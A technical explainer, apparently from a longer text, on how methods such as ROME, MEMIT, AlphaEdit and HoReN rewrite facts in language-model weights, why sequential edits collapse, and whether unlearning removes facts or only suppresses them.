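If an MLP matrix is a linear associative memory, one can calculate which change to its weights replaces one fact and disturbs the others least, and how much it disturbs each of them. ROME and MEMIT, the best-known *locate-then-edit* methods, use this calculation. They choose layers by causal tracing and then change the weights with a closed-form update instead of retraining the model.

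### Writing one fact into a matrix

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which comes from the same paper as causal tracing, edits the second matrix, $W$, of one MLP layer in the middle of the model. To make a model name Yangon as Myanmar's capital, ROME needs a key $k_e$ that represents Myanmar and a value $v_e$ that makes the model output "Yangon".

The key is the vector that enters $W$ at the last token of the subject's name. It varies with the preceding text, so Meng and colleagues average it over 50 short random openings. To find the value, they adjust the layer's output at that token by gradient descent until the model gives the new answer. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Myanmar is a" close to what they were.

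The new matrix $\hat W$ then has to return $v_e$ for $k_e$ while changing the outputs for existing keys $k_j$ as little as possible:

$$\min_{\hat W}\ \tfrac12\sum_j\|(\hat W-W)k_j\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat Wk_e=v_e$$

This is a least-squares problem with one constraint. With a vector $\Lambda$ of Lagrange multipliers, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$(\hat W-W)\,C=\Lambda k_e^\top,\qquad C=\sum_j k_jk_j^\top$$

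Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ isolates the change, and the constraint then fixes $\Lambda$:

$$\hat W=W+\frac{(v_e-Wk_e)\,(C^{-1}k_e)^\top}{k_e^\top C^{-1}k_e}$$

The change is a single outer product, like any new entry in a linear memory, but with $C^{-1}k_e$ in place of the key. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ turns the key away from directions that many existing keys share. Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia, so the method protects directions that are common among the keys for ordinary text rather than a list of particular facts.

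CounterFact, a dataset built to test ROME, contains 21,919 false statements to write into a model. After a single edit to GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96% when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects whose correct answer is still the old one, the edited model preferred that answer 75% of the time, compared with 78% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning on the new statement reduced this to 40%.

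One test changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. Two competing methods also turned Robert Millikan, another physicist, into a medical scientist, but ROME did not. The edited model then invented supporting details about Curie, such as that he developed the first vaccine.

### What the edit does to other facts

For any other key $k_j$, the update changes the memory's output by

$$(\hat W-W)k_j=p\,(v_e-Wk_e),\qquad p=\frac{k_e^\top C^{-1}k_j}{k_e^\top C^{-1}k_e}$$

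The second fact therefore receives a fraction $p$ of the change made to the first. This is the interference of an edit.

Take three keys in two dimensions: Myanmar $(1,0)$, Laos $(0.6,0.8)$ and Cambodia $(0,1)$. The keys for Myanmar and Laos overlap, with a dot product of 0.6. If one ignored the other keys and set $C$ to the identity matrix, an edit to Myanmar would pass on 60% of its change to Laos and none to Cambodia. With the actual keys,

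$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1.36&0.48\\0.48&1.64\end{pmatrix},\qquad C^{-1}k_e=\begin{pmatrix}0.82\\-0.24\end{pmatrix}$$

The coefficient is $0.30/0.82=0.37$ for Laos and $-0.24/0.82=-0.29$ for Cambodia. The update reduces the total squared damage by moving some of it from Laos to Cambodia.

If the memory returned exactly "Vientiane" for Laos before the edit, it now returns "Vientiane" plus 0.37 times the difference between "Yangon" and "Naypyidaw". With orthogonal values, "Vientiane" scores 1 and "Yangon" 0.37, so the answer for Laos is still right. Three edits that each added 0.37 to the score of the same wrong answer would change the result, because that answer would then score 1.11.

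Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, measured $p$ between 128 facts in 11 models. Most values were close to zero, but every layer of every model had some pairs with substantial overlap. The values clustered more tightly around zero in larger models. The ordinary angle between two keys does not reliably predict interference, because $C^{-1}$ changes the angles. In two Llama 3 models, most pairs were nearly at right angles only after $C^{-1}$ was taken into account.

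Some pairs had a coefficient of 1, meaning their keys were equivalent. One such pair, in the first layer of GPT-J, was the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky. Hu and colleagues report that an edit making French Mayakovsky's native language also made it Bukovsky's. They suggest that the model treats the two men as closely related. A simpler explanation is that GPT-J's first MLP layer works in parallel with the first attention layer, so its key depends only on the last token of the name, and both names probably end in the same token. This would also explain their other example, "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1". Editors normally change later layers, where the key can reflect the whole name.

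### Writing many facts at once

A user who wants to change thousands of facts could require the matrix to return all the new values exactly. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) explains that so many exact constraints would probably conflict or damage the model. MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer) therefore replaces the constraints with a second sum of squares:

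$$\min_{\hat W}\ \sum_{i}\|\hat Wk_i-v_i\|^2+\lambda\sum_j\|(\hat W-W)k_j\|^2$$

The first sum covers the new facts and the second the old ones. If the columns of $K$ are the new keys and those of $R$ are the required changes, $v_i-Wk_i$, the solution is

$$\hat W=W+RK^\top\,(\lambda C+KK^\top)^{-1}$$

The term $KK^\top$ takes account of the overlap among the new keys, so the edits can compensate for each other.

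For one new fact, the update moves the output a fraction $a/(a+\lambda)$ of the way to its new value, where $a=k_e^\top C^{-1}k_e$. In the example above, $a=0.82$, so with $\lambda=0.1$ the output for Myanmar moves 89% of the way. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the fraction approaches 1 and the update becomes the same as ROME's. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) accordingly treats ROME and MEMIT as versions of one objective, differing only in that ROME imposes the new facts exactly and MEMIT imposes them by least squares.

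MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, because smaller weight changes tend to be more robust (*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, 2022). It first finds the vector that the last of these layers should produce. With five layers, the first supplies a fifth of the change needed to reach that vector, the second a quarter of what remains, and so on until the last supplies the rest. Each layer's edit alters the inputs of the later layers, so MEMIT has to recompute the keys and the remaining change after every layer (*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, 2026).

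The joint calculation matters whenever keys overlap. If ROME edits Myanmar and then Laos in the three-key example, Laos ends up right, but Myanmar is off by 60% of the change made for Laos because the coefficient for the second edit is 0.6. Calculating both edits together with the same keys gives a matrix that returns both new values exactly.

### Collapse under sequential editing

Facts change one at a time, so a practical editing method has to make *sequential* edits to the same model. After enough edits, the model loses the earlier ones and eventually its general language ability. In *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, Singh (2026) reports that GPT-2 XL had lost all its ROME edits after 25. MEMIT and its successors last longer, but in several experiments they eventually failed in the same way.

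Hu and colleagues attribute the failure to superposition. If the interference coefficients were all zero, each edit would leave everything else intact. Because they are not, the damage to fact $j$ after $n$ edits is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}p(k_i,k_j)\,(v_i-W_{i-1}k_i)$$

where $W_{i-1}$ is the matrix just before edit $i$. An edited fact suffers only from later edits, so the newest should survive best, as in a palimpsest memory. Hu and colleagues add that the damage grows linearly with the number of edits. That would be true if the terms pointed the same way. But the coefficients average about zero, and if the terms are independent, their sum grows only as $\sqrt n$. With a typical coefficient of 0.01 and changes of equal size, it would take about 10,000 edits for the accumulated damage to equal one whole edit. Superposition explains a gradual decline better than an abrupt collapse, unless the changes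 themselves get larger.

According to Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, they do. With $C$ set to the identity matrix, one ROME edit changes the squared length of the matrix, the sum of its squared weights, by

$$\frac{\|v_e\|^2-\|Wk_e\|^2}{\|k_e\|^2}$$

The matrix grows whenever the new value, $v_e$, is longer than the one it replaces, $Wk_e$. Liu, Zhu and colleagues found that both values get longer as the matrix grows, but the new one lengthens faster. Each edit therefore enlarges the matrix, which makes later new values even longer. If every edit added 1% to the matrix's squared length, that squared length would be 53 times as large after 400 edits. The measured growth during MEMIT editing was close to exponential.

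They tested this explanation by rescaling every new value to the average length in the unedited model. With rescaling, MEMIT collapsed on Llama 3 8B at 1,500 edits instead of 400. AlphaEdit, a later method that had collapsed at 4,000 edits, lasted for all 20,877 in the test. Individual edits worked about as well as before.

The experiment shows that the length of the values matters, but it doesn't show that length acts only through the feedback loop. Interference is the coefficient times the change in value, so shorter values also directly reduce the damage to other facts. Rescaling did not prevent all the damage, since the model preferred the right answer about similar subjects 90% of the time before editing and 60% after all 20,877 edits.

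### Why batch editing survives

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, compared sequential editing with *batch* editing, which computes all the edits together. On Llama 3 8B, MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000 sequential edits, while batch editing still worked at 10,000. (The collapse points differ from those of Liu, Zhu and colleagues, who used their own threshold and test schedule.)

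Both ways of editing insert the same facts about the same subjects into the same matrices, so the keys overlap equally at the start and the matrices have the same capacity. Neither overlap nor a lack of capacity alone can have caused the collapse at 2,000 edits. The edited matrices in this model take keys with 14,336 dimensions, so 10,000 keys can be linearly independent. If they are, some matrix returns all the new values exactly.

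Overlap is still a necessary condition, since edits with no interference would give the same result in any order. What differs is how the update treats earlier edits. Plain sequential MEMIT ignores their keys. AlphaEdit and other recent methods add those keys to the matrix they invert, which makes later updates avoid them. Liu, Liu and colleagues go further and derive a sequential rule whose result equals the batch solution after every edit. If $\Delta_n$ is the total change after $n$ edits and $r_{n+1}$ is the change that the next fact needs relative to the *original* matrix, the rule is

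$$\Delta_{n+1}=\Delta_n+(r_{n+1}-\Delta_nk_{n+1})\,k_{n+1}^\top A_{n+1}^{-1},\qquad A_{n+1}=\lambda C+\sum_{i=1}^{n+1}k_ik_i^\top$$

The term $\Delta_nk_{n+1}$ subtracts what earlier edits have already done to the output for this key.

A memory with a single weight shows how much this can matter. Suppose $\lambda C=1$ and every edit has the key 1 and asks for the same change of 1 from the original output. After 10,000 edits, the weight should have changed by about 1.

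| Update rule | Total change after 10,000 edits |
|---|---|
| Ignores earlier edits | 5,000 |
| Includes earlier keys in the inverse | 8.8 |
| Also subtracts earlier changes | 0.9999 |

This is the worst case, because a real editor would request smaller changes once the model gave the new answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues prove that, in general, the change grows at most linearly under the first rule and logarithmically under the second, and stays below a fixed limit under the third. The proof assumes a maximum length for keys and requested changes. Near collapse, these lengths grow with the weights, so the exponential growth that Liu, Zhu and colleagues measured does not contradict the theorem.

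The feedback loop is consistent with the batch result. In the main experiments with the new rule, Liu, Liu and colleagues computed every key and requested change from the original weights, so a matrix that had grown could not lengthen the next value and the loop never started. Using the original model isn't strictly necessary, though. In a variant for Qwen3-8B, they computed each new value from the current, edited model and kept the accumulated sums, and 94% of the edits still worked after 10,000. Values from an edited model therefore lead to collapse only when the rule also lets errors accumulate.

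The new rule does not remove interference. On Qwen3-8B, it kept 98.8% of edits after the first 1,000 and 91.3% after 10,000, while success on reworded prompts fell from 54% to 49%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 72.5% to 70.5%. One would expect overlapping keys to produce this gradual decline.

Rounding errors can also accumulate. A faster version of the rule, which updates the inverse matrix step by step, kept only 81.2% of the 10,000 edits. Recomputing the result from the original weights each time matched batch editing in every reported score. The proof that sequential and batch editing give the same result covers only edits to one layer, or to several layers with separate objectives. It does not cover MEMIT's usual procedure, in which each layer's edit changes the keys of the next layer. In that setting, with all values computed from the original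 model, the sequential rule scored 89.7% and batch editing 92.1%.

Other remedies compute each update and then shrink it by deleting its smallest entries or components. In tests with AlphaEdit, Liu, Liu and colleagues found that these remedies allowed at most a few hundred more edits.

### Writing only in unused directions

AlphaEdit gives the old facts absolute priority. In MEMIT's objective, this corresponds to making $\lambda$ so large that the edit may not change the output for any preserved key. If the columns of $K_0$ are the preserved keys and are linearly independent, the matrix

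$$P=I-K_0(K_0^\top K_0)^{-1}K_0^\top$$

removes from any vector the part that lies in their directions. A preserved key becomes zero. AlphaEdit projects the new keys with $P$ before it computes the update, so the change has no effect on the preserved keys.

Suppose the only preserved key is that of Laos, $(0.6,0.8)$. The projection turns Myanmar's key, $(1,0)$, into $(0.64,-0.48)$, which is at right angles to Laos's key. An update in this direction can give Myanmar its new value without affecting Laos, but it has to be 1.25 times as large as an update made without the projection. If the two keys had a cosine of 0.99, it would have to be about seven times as large. If the preserved keys span the whole space, no direction is free, so in practice the method has to treat the least-used directions as free.

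The projection protects only the sample of keys used to compute it. On Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaEdit's overall score fell from 0.82 after 2,000 edits to 0.10 after 5,000. The fixed projection explains at most part of this drop. Fang, Xie and Ran (2026), in *HoReN*, attribute the drop to it because it cannot include the directions that later edits add. But when Liu, Liu and colleagues kept the projection fixed and changed only the update rule, 92.5% of AlphaEdit's edits to Llama 3 8B survived 10,000 steps. Rescaling the values also prevented the collapse without changing the projection.

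### Keeping the edits outside the weights

HoReN avoids these problems by leaving the model's weights unchanged. It attaches a separate table to one MLP layer, and each edit adds a row with a key and a value. The key is an average of the vectors at the end of the prompt, scaled to length one. When a later prompt produces a vector close enough to a stored key, the table adds the corresponding value to the layer's output. If no key is close enough, the model runs as it did before the edits.

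Before the comparison, HoReN moves $q$ a little way towards the stored keys by one damped step of a modern Hopfield network. With the keys as the rows of $K$, and rescaling to length one after each stage, the step is

$$q'=\text{softmax}(\beta qK^\top)K,\qquad q\leftarrow(1-\gamma)q+\gamma q'$$

with $\beta=20$ and $\gamma=0.1$. If almost all the weight falls on one key, a cosine of 0.78 with that key rises to 0.82. The threshold for a match is 0.80 to 0.85 in Llama models, so a step of this size can decide whether a reworded question finds its edit.

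Fang and colleagues apply the Hopfield update only once because a Hopfield network has no state for an unfamiliar cue. If they repeated the update until it converged, every prompt would end up among the stored keys, including prompts unrelated to any edit. The method therefore has to avoid convergence to attractors, and it needs a separate threshold to recognize unfamiliar prompts.

On Llama 3.1 8B, HoReN held 50,000 sequential edits from ZsRE, a set of factual questions. Scores for the edited questions, their rewordings and unrelated questions all stayed above 0.89. In a test with 1,000 edits, comparing raw vectors found the right edit for only 7% of reworded questions. Comparing their directions alone raised this to 33%, and adding the Hopfield step raised it to 93%. But the threshold stayed the same throughout, and a lower one might have achieved much of the same gain.

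In a large table, the Hopfield step may also move $q$ mostly towards an average of many keys. With 50,000 equally distant competitors, a key needs a lead of about 0.54 in cosine similarity to receive half the softmax weight, and a smaller lead results in this averaging. The method can tolerate it because it chooses the nearest key at the end.

A table that stores each edit separately cannot lose old edits the way a matrix does, but it can still apply an edit to the wrong question. On WikiBigEdit, where the control questions share subjects and relations with the edited facts, HoReN left only 63% to 68% of the control answers correct, and AlphaEdit left 17% to 27%. The table also grows by about 4 million numbers per 1,000 edits. If a fact changes twice, HoReN adds a new row and leaves the old one in place. Fang and colleagues list such conflicts as an unsolved problem.

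### What an edit does not carry with it

When Myanmar moved its capital, many other facts changed too, such as where its parliament sits and which city is the capital of the country that contains Bagan. A person who learns of the move can work out these other facts, but a key-value store has no mechanism for doing so. The form of the update suggests which questions it should get wrong.

Reverse questions are the simplest case. The editing method builds in the reversal curse because the memory works in only one direction. Meng and colleagues therefore say that changing a fact in both directions requires two edits.

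A multi-step question may not name the edited subject. The prompt "The capital of the country that contains Bagan is" has no token for Myanmar, so the edited layer never receives Myanmar's key at the position where ROME wrote the fact. The model may identify the country at a later position or in a later layer, but by then the computation has passed the edited matrix. If the model first writes "Bagan is in Myanmar", the text contains the name, and the next lookup can use the edit.

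Singh tested INLAY, an editor that keeps new facts in an external table, on multi-step questions from the MQuAKE benchmark. It answered 22.5% correctly in one pass and 47.5% when it looked up each step in turn. Its first step-by-step version answered only 5% correctly because it stopped whenever a step depended on an unedited fact. INLAY is a different kind of system from ROME, so these figures do not measure how well weight edits carry over.

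An edit to Myanmar's capital also affects every later question about Myanmar, because ROME's key represents the country rather than the question about its capital. The penalty during the search for $v_e$ limits this unwanted effect but covers only prompts like "Myanmar is a". If a batch edits both Myanmar's capital and its currency, the two edits have nearly the same key but different values, so the least-squares solution tends towards the average of the two values. Liu, Liu and colleagues list edits that share a subject among the field's open problems.

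The RippleEdits benchmark tests whether an edited model also updates the facts that follow from the edit, and whether it retains unrelated facts about the same subject. Singh compared several methods on the same 100 edits. WISE stores its edits in a second copy of some weights, and *retrieval* puts the new fact in the prompt. The scores are percentages.

| Method | GPT-J 6B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
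| No edit | 7 | 15 |
| ROME | 13 | 15 |
| AlphaEdit | 14 | 17 |
| INLAY | 23 | 29 |
| WISE | 34 | 14 |
| Retrieval | 40 | 44 |

On the newer model, ROME did no better than leaving the old fact in place. Retrieval did best on both models, which fits the difference between the two kinds of memory. A fact in the prompt is available to every layer and every later position, whereas an edit takes effect only where its key appears. Even so, retrieval failed on more than half of the questions. The sample is also small, and the models are far less capable than the best of late 2026.

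A model that stores related facts geometrically should respond differently to edits. In the earlier example of a railway line A–B–C–D, the stations lie on a circle at 0°, 30°, 60° and 90°, and adjacent stations score 0.87. To record that A is now next to D, one could move A to 120°. This raises the score for A and D from 0 to 0.87, but it also unintentionally lowers the score for A and B from 0.87 to 0. A smaller move would do less damage, so edits that fit the existing arrangement should be safer than edits that contradict it.

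Nishi and colleagues call this kind of damage *representation shattering*. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, they applied editing methods, including MEMIT, to transformers trained on synthetic facts and found that editing one fact distorted the learned geometry of others. The coefficient $p$ captures only part of this effect because it measures the change in one matrix's output for a fixed set of keys. Later layers may rely on the positions of many entities relative to each other, so a small shift in each vector can matter if it disrupts those relative positions.

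### What the benchmarks measure

An editor that stores facts outside the weights has to decide for every question whether an edit applies. Singh tested whether common benchmarks reward this decision. For 1,689 questions from three datasets, he ran every action INLAY can take: reciting a stored answer, reasoning from the retrieved evidence, or letting the model answer by itself. He then compared the best action for each question with a fixed rule that always used an edit.

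Both scored 78.74%. Every question asked for the new answer and the unedited model gives the old one, so leaving the model alone was never the only action that worked. An editor that applied an edit to every question would lose nothing on such a test. When Singh removed the relevant edit from the table for half of the questions, the best possible choice scored 4.2 percentage points more than the fixed rule.

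His conclusion that current benchmarks cannot measure this decision at all is too broad. CounterFact includes questions about similar subjects whose answers should stay the same, and WikiBigEdit has control questions that are close to the edited facts. His result applies to the questions he used, which test only whether the new answer appears. But control questions can be too easy. Meng and colleagues found that ZsRE's control questions measure damage poorly, because they are drawn from a huge range of facts and seldom concern anything near the edit. HoReN's test with 50,000 edits used ZsRE, and it scored much lower on WikiBigEdit's control questions after no more than 3,000 edits.

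## Unlearning a fact

In research on associative memories, "unlearning" first meant a way to improve recall. Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer (1983), in *‘Unlearning’ has a stabilizing effect in collective memories*, started a Hopfield network from random states, let it settle, and slightly weakened whatever state it reached. For language models, the aim is instead to delete chosen information, such as private data that the law may require a company to erase.

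### Weakening false memories

If the network settles in the state $s^f$, Hopfield and colleagues' rule changes the weight between units $i$ and $j$ by

$$\Delta W_{ij}=-\frac{\varepsilon}{d}\,s^f_i s^f_j$$

where $\varepsilon$ is small. This is Hebb's rule with the sign reversed. It raises the energy of every state by about $\frac12\varepsilon d\,m^2$, where $m$ is the state's overlap with $s^f$. A mixture of three patterns has an overlap of ½ with each of them, so unlearning the mixture raises its own energy four times as much as theirs.

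In a network of 32 units with five stored patterns, about three times as many random starting states initially led to the easiest pattern to reach as to the hardest. Repeated unlearning reduced this ratio to 1.4, because it weakens the states the network reaches most often. It also reduced the number of runs that ended in spurious attractors. Hopfield and colleagues illustrate such an attractor with a network that stores "Walter, white", "Walter, black" and "Harold, grey" but can settle on "Walter, grey". Two of the three patterns contain "Walter", while black and white cancel out, so the colour settles on grey. Too much unlearning destroys the stored patterns as well.

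*The Decimation Scheme for Symmetric Matrix Factorization* (2023) notes that most of the evidence for this procedure comes from simulations. Takeuchi, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026), in *Analysis of the Hopfield Model Incorporating the Effects of Unlearning*, calculated the effect of a related rule, which replaces the random trials with a formula:

$$W'=W-\varepsilon\,(I-\gamma W)^{-1}$$

When the network is very noisy, $\gamma$ is small and the inverse matrix approximates the correlations between units. With $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.4$, the estimated capacity rises from 0.14 to 0.27 patterns per unit. The simulations started from intact patterns, so they tested whether the patterns are stable but left untested whether the network can repair a damaged cue. *Dreaming neural networks* (2018) concludes that the best results require reinforcing true memories as well as removing false ones.

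These procedures weaken whatever state the network happens to reach. To delete a chosen pattern from a network built with Hebb's rule, one would instead set $s^f$ to that pattern and subtract its contribution from the weights once, at full strength ($\varepsilon=1$).

### Deleting an entry from a linear memory

The same subtraction works in a linear memory. Removing the outer product for fact $e$ changes the output for any other key $k_j$ to

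$$(W-v_ek_e^\top)\,k_j=Wk_j-v_e\,(k_e^\top k_j)$$

so every fact with an overlapping key shifts. If Hebb's rule built the memory, the shift is harmless. It takes away the interference that fact $e$ had caused, and the result is the matrix that would have existed if nobody had stored the fact.

In a trained memory, the entries compensate for each other, so subtracting one can damage another. Suppose two people were both born in London, their keys have length one and a dot product of 0.6, and training has made the matrix return exactly the London vector for both keys. Subtracting the first person's outer product lowers that person's score for London from 1 to 0, but also lowers the second person's from 1 to 0.4. An update that takes the other keys into account, like the one in ROME, would do less damage.

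A model can also stop giving an answer while its weights still hold the fact, because it gives only the answer with the highest score. Suppose the best wrong answer for the first person scores 0.3. All of these changes stop the model from answering "London":

| Change | Score for London | Highest other score | What remains of the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the whole entry | 0 | 0.3 | Nothing |
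| Subtract 80% of it | 0.2 | 0.3 | A fifth |
| Add a refusal with a score of 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | All of it |
| Subtract four times the entry | −3 | 0.3 | A strong trace with the opposite sign |

Only the first change is *removal*, while the others are forms of *suppression*. *Gradient ascent*, an unlearning method that runs training in reverse to make the answer less probable, can easily cause the last one because its basic form has no rule for stopping when the score reaches zero.

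A partly erased fact should return after little retraining. If each training step on the fact raises London's score by 0.05, a model with a fifth of the trace left needs three steps to exceed 0.3, and a model that never learned the fact needs seven. A quick return is therefore evidence of a remaining trace only if a model that never learned the fact takes longer.

Retraining on other facts gives clearer evidence. If "London" comes back although the new data neither contain nor imply this person's birthplace, the information must have been in the weights. A linear memory also predicts which data will bring it back. Suppose retraining lowers the refusal score for another question by 1.5. If that question's key has a dot product of 0.5 with the hidden fact's key, the hidden fact's refusal score falls from 1.5 to 0.75 and "London" returns. With a dot product of 0.2, that score falls only to 1.2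 and the fact stays hidden.

### Signs of suppression inside the model

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked at individual neurons to distinguish removal from suppression. They multiplied each neuron's activation by the gradient of the answer's probability with respect to that activation. The result is positive if the neuron supports the answer and negative if it works against it. Removal should shrink the positive contributions, but most of the methods they tested mainly strengthened the negative ones, so the models had learned to suppress the answer while much of what supported it remained.

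Yang and colleagues then retrained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a tenth of the facts it had unlearned and tested it on the others. After unlearning with four of the six existing methods, the model answered 48% to 68% of these correctly. Their own method, which penalizes growth in the negative contributions, reduced this to 15%. Guessing would score about 33% on this benchmark, so the scores of 48% to 68% are good evidence that facts had survived. Retraining the same model on unrelated instructions gave weaker evidence, because accuracy reached only 13% to 33%, no better than guessing.

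In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained a very small transformer, with about 800,000 parameters, to memorize nine texts. They then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal vectors, to distinguish the beginnings of memorized texts from similar beginnings that the model had not memorized. They always tested the probe on a text it had not been trained on. The editing method MEMIT reduced the probability of the memorized continuations from 0.978 to less than 0.0001, but the probe still classified every text correctly.

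They also trained the model to imitate a second model that had seen the same beginnings with random continuations and so had memorized none of the texts. Afterwards, the two behaved almost identically, but the probe was right up to 92% of the time on the imitator and at most 66% on the second model. This result is more informative because it includes a model that had never memorized the texts. But the probe detects only whether a model memorized a text, so it cannot show that someone could recover the content.

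A probe can also make suppression look like removal. Rupa and Andy trained a 70-million-parameter model to give memorized and unmemorized texts similar values along the direction the probe uses. One newly trained probe then misclassified every test text. Reversing its answers would make them all correct, so its 0% accuracy is not evidence of erasure. The negative score in the table is a simpler case of the same problem, since a removed fact should leave no signal, positive or negative.

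### What a quick return proves

In another of Rupa and Andy's experiments, a small transformer memorized a single secret. They edited different parts of its weights to suppress the secret, but one to three steps of training on the secret restored it. The probe classified the edited model's vectors perfectly throughout, but because the model had memorized only one text, the probe could have succeeded just by recognizing that text.

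The speed may reflect how fast such a small network learns one sentence, because the researchers did not run this test on a model that had never learned the secret. They list two steps for the unedited model, but that model already knew it. When they trained the edited model on ordinary text without the secret, the secret's probability stayed below 0.3% for all 50 steps. This is consistent with the edit having removed the secret, or having suppressed it in a way that ordinary text does not undo.

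Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, classify unlearning by two questions: does brief retraining restore the forgotten material, and did unlearning damage material that the model should have kept? They mostly used a 6-billion-parameter model, Yi-6B, with scientific abstracts and computer code as the material to forget. These are three of their results, with accuracies in percent:

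| | Forgotten material: unlearned | Forgotten material: retrained | Retained material: unlearned | Retained material: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 requests, small updates | 16.8 | 80.8 | 14.4 | 65.2 |
| 100 requests, large updates | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| 50 requests, selected weights only | 27.8 | 31.5 | 51.4 | 53.5 |

Before unlearning, the model scored 78.9% on the material to be forgotten and 65.5% on the material to be retained. Accuracy after unlearning did not clearly distinguish the recoverable model from the one that never recovered, since both failed on everything. Xu and colleagues could distinguish them by measuring how far each layer's internal vectors had moved within the plane of their two main directions of variation. The average distance was about 10 in the recoverable model and 133 in the other.

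The first row shows that a collapse in accuracy can be superficial, but it is weak evidence about individual facts. Accuracy on retained material collapsed and recovered too, so much of what returned must have been general ability. The model was also retrained on the forgotten texts themselves, which could have taught it some of the material again.

The run in the third row comes closest to removing chosen material permanently, though performance on the retained material fell by 14 points. Xu and colleagues are right to call the removal only "seemingly irreversible", because they retrained this model only on unrelated data or, in a similar run, on retained data. In their main experiments, which used other unlearning methods, retraining on as little as a tenth of the forgotten material restored performance.

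A model can also resist retraining because unlearning has broken it. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) compares 12 unlearning methods on three kinds of text: the material to forget, closely related material to keep, and general text. For each kind, it measures how much unlearning changes the sensitivity of the model's loss to each weight, using the average squared gradient.

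Three of twelve unlearning methods changed almost nothing when tested on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Of the other nine, only RMU changed the target more than related material without disrupting general text, and the difference was small (7.1% against 6.0%). A method based on preference training changed the sensitivities by 7.6% for the target and 17.8% for related material, but accuracy fell by only 9% on the target and 7% on related material. The damage to related knowledge may be latent, or the change in sensitivity may have no practical effect. Overlapping keys would explain why unlearning spreads to related material, but not why that material sometimes changes more than the target.

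Ataee and Triantafillou then retrained 11 of the 12 models:

| Effect of unlearning | Accuracy regained on forgotten material |
|---|---|
| Almost no change | Less than 1 percentage point |
| Clear change, general text mostly intact | 6 to 30 points |
| Damage to general text as well | About 1 point or less |

The models in the last group appear to have forgotten most durably, but they had also lost much of their general ability. Limited recovery of the fact is therefore evidence of removal only if the model has kept that ability. The sensitivity measure cannot by itself distinguish removal from suppression, since both change it.

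### Recovery through similar sentences

If keys represent topics, retraining on other facts about a person should be the best way to bring back a hidden fact about them. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, tested this with TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. They made a model unlearn ten of these authors, then asked it for an author's full name given their birthplace and date of birth.

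Retraining on other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born, did little to restore the names, but retraining on name questions about different authors worked much better. With one method, after 50 steps of unlearning, the other questions about the same authors restored no names, while the name questions about different authors restored some after a few updates. The model's vectors at the last token were also more alike for questions with similar wording than for questions about the same author. If these vectors determine the keys that matter, the linear memory's prediction holds, but the overlap comes from how the question is worded.

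Yoon and colleagues also found that unlearning raised the model's loss more on the standard wording of the answers ("The full name of the author is") than on the names themselves. The model had mainly stopped producing the opening of the answer, and retraining on other authors restored that opening. When the researchers reworded the questions in many ways before unlearning, 50 steps of unlearning were enough to keep the names from returning, and the model retained more information about the other authors.

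BLUR, an earlier benchmark, attributed the recovery of unlearned facts to further training on related topics. But its models were trained for more steps on some datasets than on others, and most of the advantage of related topics disappeared when Yoon and colleagues equalized the number of steps. In a test with facts about Harry Potter, training on meaningless filler text restored about as much as training on text about the books. The filler contained no facts about Harry Potter, so the recovered facts must have remained in the weights after unlearning.

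However, the experiment with authors does not rule out topical keys. The related questions contain the author's name and train the model to go from a name to a birthplace, but the test questions omit the name and require the opposite direction. A one-way memory would gain little from this training even if its keys represented only topics. A fairer comparison would train and test in the same direction.

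### Changing the layers that look facts up

In Geva and colleagues' account of recall, early MLP layers look up a subject's properties and later layers extract the one needed. If this is right, unlearning that changes only the extraction would leave the property in the subject's vector, and a different question might still retrieve it.

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested whether changes to the lookup layers last longer than changes to components chosen by causal tracing. They taught three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. In one condition they changed only the lookup layers, which are the MLP layers in which a probe became able to read an athlete's sport. In another they changed the same number of weights in the components chosen by causal tracing. They then retrained each model on the true sports of half the athletes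 and tested it on the rest. The models recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten information after changes guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after changes to the lookup layers.

Other tests support this. After edits to the parts chosen by causal tracing, a probe could still read the true sport from the early layers almost perfectly, and only changes to the lookup layers carried over well to multiple-choice questions. Hase and colleagues had found that causal tracing does not predict where an edit will succeed. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that location can still affect how long a change lasts, if researchers locate the lookup itself rather than the parts with the largest effect on the output.

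The evidence for durability comes from a single task, because in the others retraining restored the facts either too easily or not at all, regardless of which weights had changed. The task has only three sports to choose from, so a model that had lost the fact would guess correctly about a third of the time. A recovery of 20% suggests that the models often kept giving the wrong sport they had been taught. This would mean that the fact was replaced rather than removed, and replacing a fact durably may be easier.

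### Facts that follow from other facts

All of these predictions assume that each fact has its own entry, but a geometric memory may have no entry to delete. For example, a model might compare stored latitudes to say which city is farther north. If those latitudes put Oslo north of Berlin and Berlin north of Rome, they must also put Oslo north of Rome. Unlearning only the last fact would require blocking the answer after the comparison, which suppresses the fact rather than deleting it.

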